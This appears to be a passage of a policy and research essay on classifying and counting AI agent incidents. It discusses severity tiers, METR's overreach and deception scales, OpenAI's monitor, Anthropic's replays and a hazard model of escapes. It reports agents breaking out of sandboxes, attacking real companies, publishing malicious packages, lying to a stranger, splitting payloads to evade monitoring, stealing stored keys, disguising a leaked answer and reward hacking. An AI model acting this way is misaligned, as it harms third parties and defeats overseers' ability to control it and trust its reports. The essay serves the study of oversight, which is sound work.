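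*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the four kinds of harm that make an event an incident for the OECD: injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal obligations, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by a similar but narrower list. These lists cover almost any harm an agent might do, but they contain no quantities. People may also disagree about whether copying four private code repositories harms property or harms nobody until someone uses the code.

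*OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, a page on the OECD's online incident monitor, classifies the break-in at Hugging Face as an incident on the grounds that it disrupted critical infrastructure. An AI system wrote this explanation, and the site warns readers not to treat it as the OECD's official view. The label seems right, but the reason is doubtful, because most people wouldn't put Hugging Face in the same category as a power grid or a water supply, even though it is important to AI developers. Under a rule that counted compromised servers, the break-in would have received the same label whether or not Hugging Face is critical infrastructure.

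*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, a 2026 paper, adapts a four-level scale from a U.S. military safety standard. In its version, a failure is catastrophic if it compromises the integrity of the whole process, critical if it produces materially incorrect results, marginal if the results are degraded but usable, and negligible if it hardly affects operations. A company could use this scale to decide which failures a person should look at first. The scale is weaker for comparing companies, because each would have to decide for itself what "materially incorrect" means.

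The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has a scale specifically for loss of control. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists seven warning signs, which it calls indicators. They include deception, manipulation, unauthorized resource acquisition and goal misgeneralization, which means competently pursuing a goal that the designers did not intend. Its levels run from 0 to 5:

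- At Level 0, AI systems operate normally.
- At Level 1, indicators appear only in research or controlled tests.
- At Level 2, there are isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator.
- At Level 3, incidents follow a consistent pattern across deployments, or two or more indicators appear in the same system.
- Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.
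- At Level 5, control has broken down and harm is occurring on a large scale.

In August, IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) applied this scale to the summer's incidents at Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI, and put them at Level 2. At least two seem to qualify for Level 3, which IST describes as requiring only two indicators in the same system. IST found two in the Hugging Face case and three in the most serious AISI case. The AISI case, in which the agent used invented identities, could arguably be Level 4. AISI found no real harm, so that depends on whether Level 4 requires all of its conditions or just one.

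IST chose Level 2 because the incidents had moved beyond the test environment and shared one indicator, unauthorized resource acquisition. Someone else could argue for Level 1 because every agent involved was taking part in a test. If violations are classified by consequence, the effects on real companies should decide the level. Kumar and colleagues take this approach in their registry, where even a controlled test can have a real consequence for a third party.

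IST's scale combines the amount of harm, the agent's behaviour and the number of similar incidents. That suits its purpose, which is to warn policymakers about the overall state of AI risk, much as a terrorism threat level does for terrorism. It is less suited to classifying single events. An event can't be "widespread", and its level shouldn't rise because another developer had a similar incident the following month.

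The AI Incident Database, a public collection of incidents, takes nearly the opposite approach to API's. Sidhu and colleagues explain that it hosts several classification systems side by side, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. That is sensible for a collection, but a total used to judge companies needs a rule that settles such disagreements, even if somewhat arbitrarily.

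### An illustrative set of tiers for agents

The chemical tiers have been recommended for a new field before. In 2011, the National Research Council advised the managers of two American plants for destroying chemical weapons to adopt API's four tiers with one change, which was to replace the quantity thresholds for chemical weapons with a rule that any unintended release counts. This would let the plants keep the structure while using a threshold that suited their own hazard.

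A version for AI agents might look like the table below. The thresholds are invented for illustration, and no developer uses them. Each counted event is a completed violation, and a "system" is a computer or account the agent had no authority to use.

| Tier | What would count |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent ran code on or altered at least 10 systems, copied private records about at least 1,000 people, caused at least $100,000 in costs, or caused an injury that needed hospital admission |
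| 2 | No Tier 1 threshold met, but the agent ran code on or altered at least one system, copied private records about at least 100 people, caused at least $2,500 in costs, or caused an injury that needed more than first aid |
| 3 | A barrier or a person blocked the attempt, or the violation took effect but stayed below every Tier 2 threshold |
| 4 | Measures of the safeguards, such as the share of test environments whose internet connection someone checked before the run |

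For systems and records, the table uses the same tenfold step as between the chemical industry's Tier 1 and Tier 2 quantities. The dollar thresholds are taken from the industry.

Four events from 2026 show how the tiers would work. Three are familiar: the break-in at Hugging Face, the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published, and the code that an agent in AISI's test tried to get into a public software project. The fourth involved an internal OpenAI model told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. IST reports that the model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment (sandbox) so that it could submit its work to a public project on the code-sharing site GitHub.

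| Event | Consequence | Illustrative tier |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Agents ran code on 41 servers | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5's package | Code ran on 15 systems | 1 |
| OpenAI model's public submission | A public post, with no reported damage | 3 |
| Malicious code in AISI's test | A human maintainer rejected it | 3 |

Two of the four events would appear in a published total, and the chemical industry's severity points would also distinguish between them. Fifteen systems is 1.5 times the Tier 1 threshold and would score one point, while 41 is about four times the threshold and would score three.

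If the threshold were 20 systems instead of 10, the package would drop to Tier 2. The public submission would rise to Tier 2 if the model ran code on one of OpenAI's own machines while escaping from its sandbox, because that machine would count as a system. Under the chemical rules, by contrast, a leak from one closed system into another would not count. A standard for agents would have to state whether a developer's internal network is part of the containment.

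The tier for AISI's case is the most controversial result. IST considers the case the most worrying incident it reviewed, because the agent combined hacking with manipulating people. But when classified by consequence, it belongs in the lowest tier of actual events, and developers who followed the chemical industry's practice would leave it out of the public figures.

A supporter of the tiers could reply that Tier 3 doesn't mean "unimportant". CCPS advises companies to decide how thoroughly to investigate a near miss by its potential as well as its actual consequences. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code, it could have reached everyone who installed the software, so AISI's case would deserve a full investigation. But this guidance helps only people who know about the event. AISI chose to publish it, and a company whose reporting duties ended at Tier 2 might not have. A sensible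 rule for agents would be to publish descriptions of near misses with Tier 1 potential but leave them out of the totals.

Tier 4 may be more useful for agents than its place at the bottom suggests. IST found the same three conditions in all the incidents it reviewed: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was a route to the internet. A developer can check for all three before a test begins. The value of this check is easy to exaggerate, since many tests without incidents probably met the same conditions. Still, a developer could report the share of its tests that had live monitoring, and could learn that the share was low before a break-in happened.

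### Where the analogy strains

The main difficulty is that agents have no agreed equivalent of "quantity released". A kilogram of a given chemical is much the same at every plant, so the industry only had to decide what quantities of different materials were comparable. Even that was hard enough to make the metric of the 1990s fail. For agents, one could count systems, records, accounts or requests, and these counts can rank the same incidents differently. An agent that takes over one bank's main server may do more damage than one that runs harmless code on 15 laptops, but counting systems would put it in a lower tier.

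The consequences of exposing private data are especially hard to measure. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. If each row held a customer's medical history, copying them would be a Tier 2 event in the illustration and would arguably deserve Tier 1. If the rows held prices of spare parts, no people would be affected.

The chemical industry handled a similar problem by sorting materials into classes, and one could do the same with data. Medical records might have a lower threshold than email addresses. For the most dangerous items, such as administrator passwords, the rule for chemical weapons might be best, so that copying even one would count. But a password's danger depends on what it opens, and unlike a poisonous gas, a password becomes harmless once its owner changes it.

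It can also be unclear how much data got out. Engineers can estimate the size of a chemical leak from the level in the tank or the size of the hole, but when an agent copies a file, the original stays in place. Logs may show that the agent opened a database but not which rows it kept, and some systems will have poor logs or none. A standard would need a default for such cases. It could assume that the agent copied everything it could reach, which would be harsh but would give companies a reason to keep better logs.

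The definition of cost needs changing too. In the chemical rules, direct cost includes repairs and clean-up but excludes lost business and the cost of assessing the damage. In one CCPS example, an explosion causes $300,000 in repairs and $4 million in lost production, and only the repairs count. After a computer break-in, there may be nothing to repair, and the investigation can be most of the expense. Under the chemical definition, even OpenAI's log search, at more than $500,000 a day, would count as zero. The illustrative tiers make sense only if "costs" includes investigation.

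Copying the one-hour rule would also be a mistake. Chemical releases tend to be sudden, and a fast leak is usually more dangerous than a slow one. According to IST, the agents' actions at Hugging Face extended over four and a half days, or about one compromised server every two and a half hours. The break-in would be a Tier 2 event under an hourly threshold unless ten of the 41 servers were compromised within a single hour. The malicious package reached its 15 systems in about an hour, so it would stay in Tier 1 and outrank the larger incident. It would be better to count everything that happened across the whole incident.

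A patient agent can also be more dangerous than a fast one because people have less chance of noticing it. This weakens the argument that severe events are hard to miss. Anthropic reported three incidents in July, the earliest from April, and learned of them only when it searched its records that month. Automated monitoring also has gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

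Harm can also come long after the violation. An agent might copy a password in July, and a criminal might find it in a public log and use it in December. The event would look like a Tier 3 violation with no damage in July, but it might meet a Tier 1 threshold by December if anyone traced the criminal's break-in back to the agent's violation. Companies could publish provisional tiers and revise them, as governments do with economic statistics. But recent months would then tend to look safer than earlier ones, because there had been less time for the harm to come to light.

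## The view that violations should be classified by what the agent knowingly did

One argument for grading violations by conduct is that the transcript records what the agent did as it did it, while the harm can take months to appear. Another is that harm depends heavily on luck, since an agent can do something alarming without causing damage and a well-behaved agent can break something by accident.

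*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a harmless but alarming event. A version of the model ran a database query that was too broad and came across answers it was not allowed to see. It submitted the leaked value anyway, but widened its confidence interval (the range it gave as probably containing the true value) so that the answer would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Anthropic did not see this behaviour in the final version, but an agent that disguises where an answer came from could do the same in a drug trial.

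For an accident, take the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's incident from January 2026. Anthropic reports that it knocked its own target offline by giving it a network address that another machine was using. If the target had held a hospital's records, the damage could have been severe, but the agent had no use for a broken target. It tried to abandon the task, failed because of a faulty setting, and tried seven more times. (It later broke into a third party's system, which is harder to excuse.)

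### METR's two scales

METR's catalogue scores each incident on two scales, overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). In METR's *Progress Report* (2026), examples of overreach include breaking out of a sandbox, getting around safeguards and acquiring resources the agent was not meant to have. Examples of deception include lying to users, erasing evidence and choosing a method because it is less likely to be detected.

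Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, regardless of how much damage it did. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Higher up, it subverts routine security or monitoring. In the highest, it resists people who are investigating it or trying to shut it down.

Claude Opus 4.7 then scores the incident within its tier. For overreach, the score reflects how hard the same act would have been for a human, and for deception, how hard the behaviour would be to discover reliably. The scores therefore partly measure skill. If two agents are equally willing to break into a server and only one knows how, the skilled one will score higher. That makes sense for estimating present danger, but the less skilled agent's successor may be more skilled and just as willing.

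A tester can measure an agent's willingness to commit a violation separately from its ability by making the violation easy. Anthropic did this by simulating the Hugging Face attack with deliberately simple security flaws. None of eight ordinary Claude models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat on its tasks did so in 38% of runs.

METR was investigating whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, so oversight was a fitting yardstick. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

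Of the 44 incidents, METR took 18 from its own tests of what models can do, 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the other two anonymously. The 44 do not include the summer's break-ins.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from the logs, so METR believes routine monitoring could catch all of these incidents if companies applied it. A test in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI gives this some support. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but METR judged that monitoring the researcher's notes would have exposed the plan almost immediately.

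The figure of 25 out of 44 describes the incidents METR selected and shouldn't be read as a rate. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating, but after a quick review it included only the ones it found most interesting. It also left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose. A smaller concern is that seven of the incidents come from the system card for Opus 4.7, the model that does the scoring. Nothing METR reports suggests that this distorted the results, but a model from another developer would be easier to defend.

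### Grading an incident

The three cases from OpenAI's blog post are probably the three it published when describing how it monitors its own coding agents. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* gives the details. In one case, an agent received an "access denied" error and guessed that antivirus or monitoring software was responsible. It tried splitting its payload (the content it wanted to get past the block) into many small steps, so that none would look suspicious alone, and disguising the content. These attempts failed, and the agent then found a solution within the rules.

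METR's general description of the tiers is enough to grade the incident provisionally. The agent's overreach ranks above the bottom tier because it tried to defeat a security control, but well below the top because it never resisted a human investigation. It belongs with the incidents in which agents subverted routine security. The agent's deception ranks at about the same level because it chose its methods to avoid detection. Another grader might argue for a lower tier because ordinary controls stopped the agent.

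In another of OpenAI's cases, an agent repeatedly failed to log in to Slack, so it took access keys from the computer's built-in password store and used them to get in. The overreach is similar, but AiNews mentions no attempt to hide it, so the deception score would be near the bottom. A single severity score would hide this difference, which matters for prevention. Better access controls might have been enough to stop the agent that took the keys, but the agent that split up its payload was trying to get around the controls.

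In the remaining case, which is harder to classify, a user's program repeatedly asked a model for the time, and the model eventually began replying with instructions meant to manipulate the program, including orders to take destructive actions. OpenAI thought this was more likely confusion than deliberate manipulation. If so, the overreach score would stay low because of METR's word "knowingly", however alarming the instructions were.

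### What OpenAI's monitor counts

OpenAI's monitoring covers far more activity than METR's catalogue. Its monitor, the model GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the full record of each session, including the agent's reasoning, and assigns a category and a severity level within 30 minutes of the session's end. AiNews lists the categories by how often they occur:

| Frequency | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Common (each under 1% of traffic) | Getting around restrictions; misreporting what the agent did; hiding uncertainty from the user |
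| Uncommon | Asking for needless confirmations; reward hacking, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes |
| Rare but high severity | Sending data to unapproved services; destructive actions, such as deleting stored data |
| Very rare | Obeying instructions planted in data; planting instructions to manipulate a monitor or grader |
| Seen only in artificial tests | Sandbagging (hiding one's abilities), sabotage and scheming |

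Over about five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and none triggered the highest level. If "tens of millions" means 20 million to 90 million, there was one moderate alert for every 20,000 to 90,000 sessions. SecurityBrief New Zealand also reports that many of the alerts came from staff who were deliberately provoking misbehaviour, so the rate for ordinary work was lower still.

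The common behaviours could far outnumber the alerts. Just under 1% of 20 million sessions would be almost 200,000. OpenAI gives only the upper limit, so the true figure may be much smaller.

OpenAI's severity levels seem to combine conduct and consequences. Deleting stored data counts as severe because of the damage. But OpenAI reserves the highest level for rare, high-stakes misalignment, such as coherent scheming, and nothing reached that level even though agents sometimes destroyed data. A carefully planned scheme that harmed nobody could therefore be rated more severe than deleting a disk.

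The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported, along with others they had not. This is a weak test because employees are likely to notice the obvious cases, and OpenAI says it can't yet estimate how many cases the monitor misses. The company later upgraded the monitoring of one of its models. When it re-tested the earlier failures, the new system caught significantly more misaligned actions, according to *OpenAI pauses advanced AI model after repeated security evasions*.

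### The trouble with "knowingly"

Classifying violations by what an agent knowingly did requires evidence of what it knew. The obvious source is its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes between actions. Anthropic relied on this in July, when it accepted the explanation that its models had attacked real companies because they mistook the internet for part of a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that the internet was part of a simulation while publishing its malicious package.

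In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had since run experiments on the transcripts.

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence it had encountered, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each output from the incident without the surrounding transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so for only about 1% of its actions. It described the output as part of the simulation for 72% and ignored the question for the rest.

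The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. That share fell to about 15% within 200 actions and was near zero when the model published the package. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise.

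Asking an agent what it believes is an unreliable way to learn what it knew. A better test is to change the evidence and see whether the agent's actions change. Anthropic added signs that the network was real, then replayed Mythos 5's run from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without the signs.

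When a blunter message, a single line of output, stated that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. This counts against the harshest reading, that its talk of a simulation was pure pretence, because a model indifferent to real harm would have carried on. It seems to have continued only while the evidence left some room for doubt.

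A simpler part of the explanation may be that what an agent has just been doing can outweigh a rule it read a few turns earlier. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect".

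Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the translation indicated that the environment was real. The translations can contain fabricated content, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

Anthropic found two faults, in varying degrees, across the incidents. It uses "biased reasoning" for reading evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is already doing, and "recklessness" for continuing to pursue a task even when this could lead to harm.

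"Knowingly" can also refer to different things, such as knowing that a target is real or knowing that an action is unauthorized. When asked during replays, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 89% of the time that the company it attacked was real. It also claimed 75% of the time that it had authorization, but when Anthropic asked who had granted this, it acknowledged every time that its actions were not permitted.

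Further signs that the company was real barely changed how often Opus 4.7 engaged with the site (67% of replays, against 69% without them). A banner on the site forbidding access cut this to 23%, most of which was harmless reading, and a note from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 knowingly attacked a real company, but it may not have knowingly exceeded its scope. METR's definition depends on scope, so a strict grader might score Opus 4.7 lower than the people whose data it took would think fair.

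### One transcript is a small sample

The replays also made the internal research model look worse. It had come out best in July because it stopped its attack. Anthropic then saw a pattern consistent with more advanced models behaving better, though it cautioned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. In September, Anthropic replayed the decisive moment many times, for up to ten actions each, and the model stopped in only 5.5% of the replays.

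If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

An agent's conduct in a single run depends on luck, which is a problem for anyone who classifies by conduct because consequences depend on luck. A catalogue that graded the research model from its transcript would credit it with restraint that it usually did not show. Replays can correct this, but outside testers can run them only if they have both the transcript and access to the model. They seldom have both for the incidents METR collects from public reports.

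Replays are also flawed because they begin partway through a transcript that already contains bad behaviour, which may encourage more of it. Anthropic used other AI models to classify most of the results and could not check them all by hand. It has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage, so the lack of response to added evidence is a firmer finding than the 45% figure.

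### Grading from visible signs

A supporter of grading by conduct can reply that a grader could rely on signs that anyone with the transcript can check, without settling what the model believed. The signs would be that someone stated a rule, the agent restated it, and the agent then acted against it. Courts do something similar when they infer what a defendant knew from the documents the defendant received.

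Anthropic's incidents are a difficult test of this, because the first sign is missing. The prompts didn't say which systems were in scope. The agents nevertheless wrote things that a grader could use:

| Model | What it wrote | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "not okay" | Decided that the internet was simulated and went on to publish |
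| Opus 4.7 | The site had 433 real users | Read user data and deleted an account |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Some machines were probably not part of its challenge | Went on to break into a third party's machine |
| Internal research model | It had reached a real company that was out of scope | Stopped |

A grader would not need a theory of machine belief to rate the research model's last decision lower for overreach than the other three. All four would score low for deception, because Anthropic found that Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions.

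Mythos 5's use of invented identities in AISI's test would score higher. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) sums up the model's behaviour as "severe overreach and dishonesty", which is close to METR's two scales. But METR's examples of deception mostly concern agents that mislead their users or evade monitoring, while Mythos 5 misled a stranger. A standard would have to state whether lies to third parties count as deception or overreach.

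Like Anthropic, AISI's researchers at first had difficulty determining intent. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that they were not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. The researchers then ran simulated versions of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

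Anthropic's simulations show how much this recommendation affects the count of violations. In a test modelled on the summer's incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In every one of those runs, it had expressed the view that the environment, or at least the people in it, were fake. If graders accepted this as an excuse, they would count no knowing violations. The model was right, and the test software was designed to draw out bad behaviour, so the 82% figure does not show how often the model would act this way in ordinary use. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took at least one severely harmful action in 31% and 33% of runs.

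A model's excuses can mislead automated graders too. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcript of the package incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Graders could guard against this by grading the actions before reading the reasoning, then letting the reasoning raise the grade but never lower it. This would sometimes be unfair to an agent that made an honest mistake, though the mistake could still appear in the written description.

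Such a rule penalises agents that write down their doubts, because an agent that never mentions a restriction leaves less evidence that it knowingly violated it. METR found that the most advanced models still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so for now this evidence usually exists. But a developer could lower its count of knowing violations by training its models to reveal less, without improving their behaviour.

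## The view that only rates per opportunity can be compared

Grading violations by conduct or consequences doesn't account for how many chances the agents had to commit them. People who hold the third view would therefore compare only rates, meaning the number of violations divided by the number of opportunities to commit one.

A denominator alone doesn't make two rates comparable. AISI recorded violations in 10 of 122 runs, while Anthropic's first search found them in six of 141,006, a rate almost 2,000 times lower. Claude Mythos 5 took part in both sets of tests, so differences between models are unlikely to explain the whole gap. AISI included failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only cases where a model gained access. Anthropic's runs also came from several hacking benchmarks, including Cybench, CyberGym and ExploitBench, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During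 Model Security Evaluations* (2026). Agents in some of those runs may have had no reason to leave the test network.

A violation is completed only when an agent attempts it and the barrier fails to stop it. The rate of completed violations therefore can't show whether a developer has a badly behaved agent or a badly built test environment, and the two problems need different remedies.

### Bouke's model of a run

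Bouke treats a run as a series of steps, with several outcomes competing to end it. Medical statisticians use the same mathematics for patients who might die of either heart disease or cancer, since whichever comes first removes the chance of the other. For an agent, each step has one of four outcomes:

- **Completion:** the agent finishes the task within its authority.
- **Safe stop:** the agent reports that it can't do the task within bounds, or asks a human, and does nothing more.
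- **Escape:** the agent does something out of bounds and it takes effect.
- **Continuation:** none of these happens, and the run goes on to the next step.

A blocked attempt counts as continuation because the agent can try again, but the log should mark it separately. If a monitor can halt a run, its intervention is a fifth outcome.

The hazard of an outcome is the probability that it happens at a given step, provided the run has lasted that long. Bouke splits the escape hazard, *e*, into two parts:

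*e* = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is the attempt rate, the probability that the agent tries an out-of-bounds action at that step, and *b* is the boundary yield, the probability that such an attempt takes effect. If an agent tries to open a forbidden folder at 2% of steps and the file system allows half of those attempts, the escape hazard is 1% per step.

The next quantity is the chance that a run ends in an escape within its step budget, *K*. An agent can't escape at step 10 if it finished its task at step 6, so the chance of escaping at each step has to be multiplied by the chance that the run is still going. Adding up these products gives the cumulative probability. If the hazards stay the same throughout the run, the sum simplifies to

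*F*(*K*) = (*e*/*h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*]

where *h* is the chance per step that the run ends for any reason. Without a monitor, *h* is the sum of the hazards of completion, safe stop and escape. The fraction *e*/*h* is the share of endings that are escapes, and the part in square brackets is the chance that the run has ended by step *K*.

### Two developers with identical agents

Suppose two developers have agents that behave identically. At each step, an agent completes its task with probability 0.04, stops safely with probability 0.02 and attempts something out of bounds with probability 0.02. Both developers allow 20 steps. Developer A's barriers let through half of all attempts, and Developer B's let through one in 20.

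For Developer A, *e* is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 and *h* is 0.07, so one in seven endings is an escape. The chance that a run has ended by step 20 is 1 − 0.93^20, or about 76.6%. The chance that it has ended in an escape is a seventh of that, or 10.9%. For Developer B, *e* is 0.001 and *h* is 0.061, and the same calculation gives 1.2%.

These are the results to expect from 10,000 runs each:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
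|---|---|---|
| Runs completed within bounds | 4,376 | 4,695 |
| Runs ending in a safe stop | 2,188 | 2,348 |
| Runs ending in an escape | 1,094 | 117 |
| Runs that used up their steps | 2,342 | 2,840 |
| Blocked attempts | 1,094 | 2,230 |
| Runs with at least one attempt, blocked or not | 2,028 | 2,028 |

The two agents are the same, but only the last row shows this. If both developers published only escapes, A would look about nine times as bad as B. If they published only blocked attempts, B would look twice as bad as A, because B's barriers stop nearly every attempt.

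The escape rate also depends on the step budget. Developer A's rate would be 4.3% with five steps and 14.3% with no limit. Two testers could therefore publish very different figures for the same agent behind the same barrier because one allowed fewer steps.

Bouke rearranges the formula to find the largest step budget that keeps the risk below a chosen limit. To keep escapes under 5% of runs, Developer A could allow only five steps, while Developer B could allow any number because its rate never rises above 1.6%. But cutting Developer A's runs from 20 steps to five would also reduce the share of tasks it completes from 44% to 17%.

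If a task is impossible within bounds, no run can end with the agent completing it within bounds. Developer A's escape rate would then be 15% within 20 steps and 33% with no step limit. If the agents also never stopped to ask for help, every run without a step limit would eventually end in an escape.

Something similar may have happened before the break-in at Hugging Face. Bouke calculates that test tasks no model had solved were 47 times as likely as the others to come up on the agents' message board. The ratio is per task because OpenAI didn't publish attempts per step. A task that no model has solved may also be hard rather than impossible. But the result fits OpenAI's explanation, which included impossible tasks among the causes.

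### How far conduct and barriers can be separated

Two experiments show that researchers can vary one part while holding the other constant. In a test by Ying and colleagues (2026) that Bouke reviews, the forbidden tools worked throughout, so the yield was always 1. Agents lost control in 62% of runs with weakened limits on their authority, and in none after the researchers restored the original limits.

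Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, did the reverse by having 113 people without software backgrounds supervise the same scripted day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action themselves, some relied on an AI reviewer, and some set rules in advance for categories such as spending money or deleting things.

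The standing rules let through about 60% of the overreaching actions, compared with roughly 46% for the AI reviewer and 40% for case-by-case approval. These gaps are uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then often said yes when the system asked. The attempts were identical, so none of this difference can have come from the agent. The result also shows that a barrier can be a person, who may give way much more often than a firewall.

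Outside such experiments, the attempt rate and the yield are harder to separate. Bouke warns that the yield depends partly on what the agent tries, just as the attempt rate depends partly on earlier refusals. If a developer installs a new model that is better at getting through a firewall, the yield can rise even if the firewall hasn't changed.

Hazards are also unlikely to stay constant. In Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5, a reminder about scope lost much of its effect within three turns, which suggests that attempt rates can change quickly during a run. Bouke's general formula allows a different hazard at every step, but estimating all of them takes far more data.

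The model also counts only the first escape in each run, so a run in which an agent scans 9,000 outside machines counts the same as one in which it touches a single machine. Measuring how bad the escapes were still requires a severity scale.

### What the logs must record

To estimate these quantities, a developer needs a record of every step, including those where nothing went wrong. For each step, Bouke would record the outcome and whether any out-of-bounds attempt took effect. The log should also include the step budget, whether the agent knew it, and whether the agent could have completed the task within bounds.

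Another field records whether the agent tried to stop and whether the software let it. Without this field, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that repeatedly tried to abandon its task would look like an agent that never considered stopping. Its safe-stop hazard in the hazard model was zero because of a fault in the test software.

Runs that use up their budget should be recorded as censored, meaning that observation ended before the outcome was known. Statisticians do the same with patients who are still alive when a medical trial ends, counting them as neither cured nor dead. In the example, 2,342 of Developer A's runs used up their budget. If Developer A recorded them as failures, nobody could tell them apart from runs in which the agent had done something wrong or had sensibly stopped.

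Testers also have to fix the definition of a step and the budget in advance. If a tester ends runs early whenever they look dangerous, the remaining runs will look safer than they should. Agents that hide their actions cause a similar error, because a monitor that only watches will miss some attempts and the estimated attempt rate will be too low.

### What the audit found

Bouke checked 22 incidents and 102 evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026, and found that no evaluation recorded every field needed to estimate the full model.

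| What the evaluation recorded | Number out of 102 |
|---|---|
| A violation of the agent's scope or of the task's rules | 87 |
| A safe stop, as an outcome in its own right | 26 |
| Both of these | 20 |
| Running out of budget separately from failure, at least in part | 20 |
| Step-by-step records released, at least in part | 26 |

The evaluations also used 17 units for a step, from a tool call to a minute of elapsed time. Bouke's model can't convert between them. An attempt rate of 0.02 per tool call equals one of 0.02 per minute only if the agent makes one call a minute.

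A few tests recorded both attempted and completed violations, and the choice of measure can change which result looks better. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) found that one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%. In another test in Bouke's sample, a model attempted them in 23 of 25 runs (92%) but completed them in only three (12%). The second result looks slightly worse than the first on attempts but much better on completed violations.

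Neglecting safe stops is probably the more serious omission. In *ImpossibleBench* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini gave GPT-5 programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. On one set, it cheated 54% of the time, but only 9% when it could flag a task for a human, a large drop for such a simple measure. But the test did not record flagging as a separate outcome, so Bouke could not tell how much of the drop came from the agent asking for help instead of cheating and how much from other changes in its behaviour caused by the new option.

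The incident reports have a different weakness. A report usually begins with an attempt that worked, and none of these reports gave the number of blocked attempts before it. A barrier that fails once in a thousand tries therefore looks much like one that always fails. An out-of-bounds action took effect in 20 of the 22 incidents, and 19 incidents involved an open route to the internet, but this doesn't mean that barriers fail about 90% of the time.

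The reports also left out much about the agents' alternatives. Six described tasks that the agent couldn't complete within bounds, but nine didn't make clear whether it could. Five didn't mention stopping, and in 13 the agent carried on when it could have stopped. One exception was Google's Gemini, which stopped in all three of its break-ins once it recognised that the target was real.

Bouke's counts involve judgement. Two readers of the incident reports agreed only 55% of the time on whether a task was possible, mostly because one inferred an answer where the other wrote "unknown". The audit also looked for the fields that Bouke's own model needs, and a benchmark built to answer another question isn't defective for lacking them. The main finding is more reliable than the individual counts, because Bouke resolved every partial or unclear answer in the evaluations' favour and still no evaluation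 with step-by-step records met all the conditions.

### AuthorizationBench

A tester can avoid part of this problem by leaving the forbidden action unblocked. Nearly every attempt should then succeed, so the rate of completed violations should be close to the rate of attempts.

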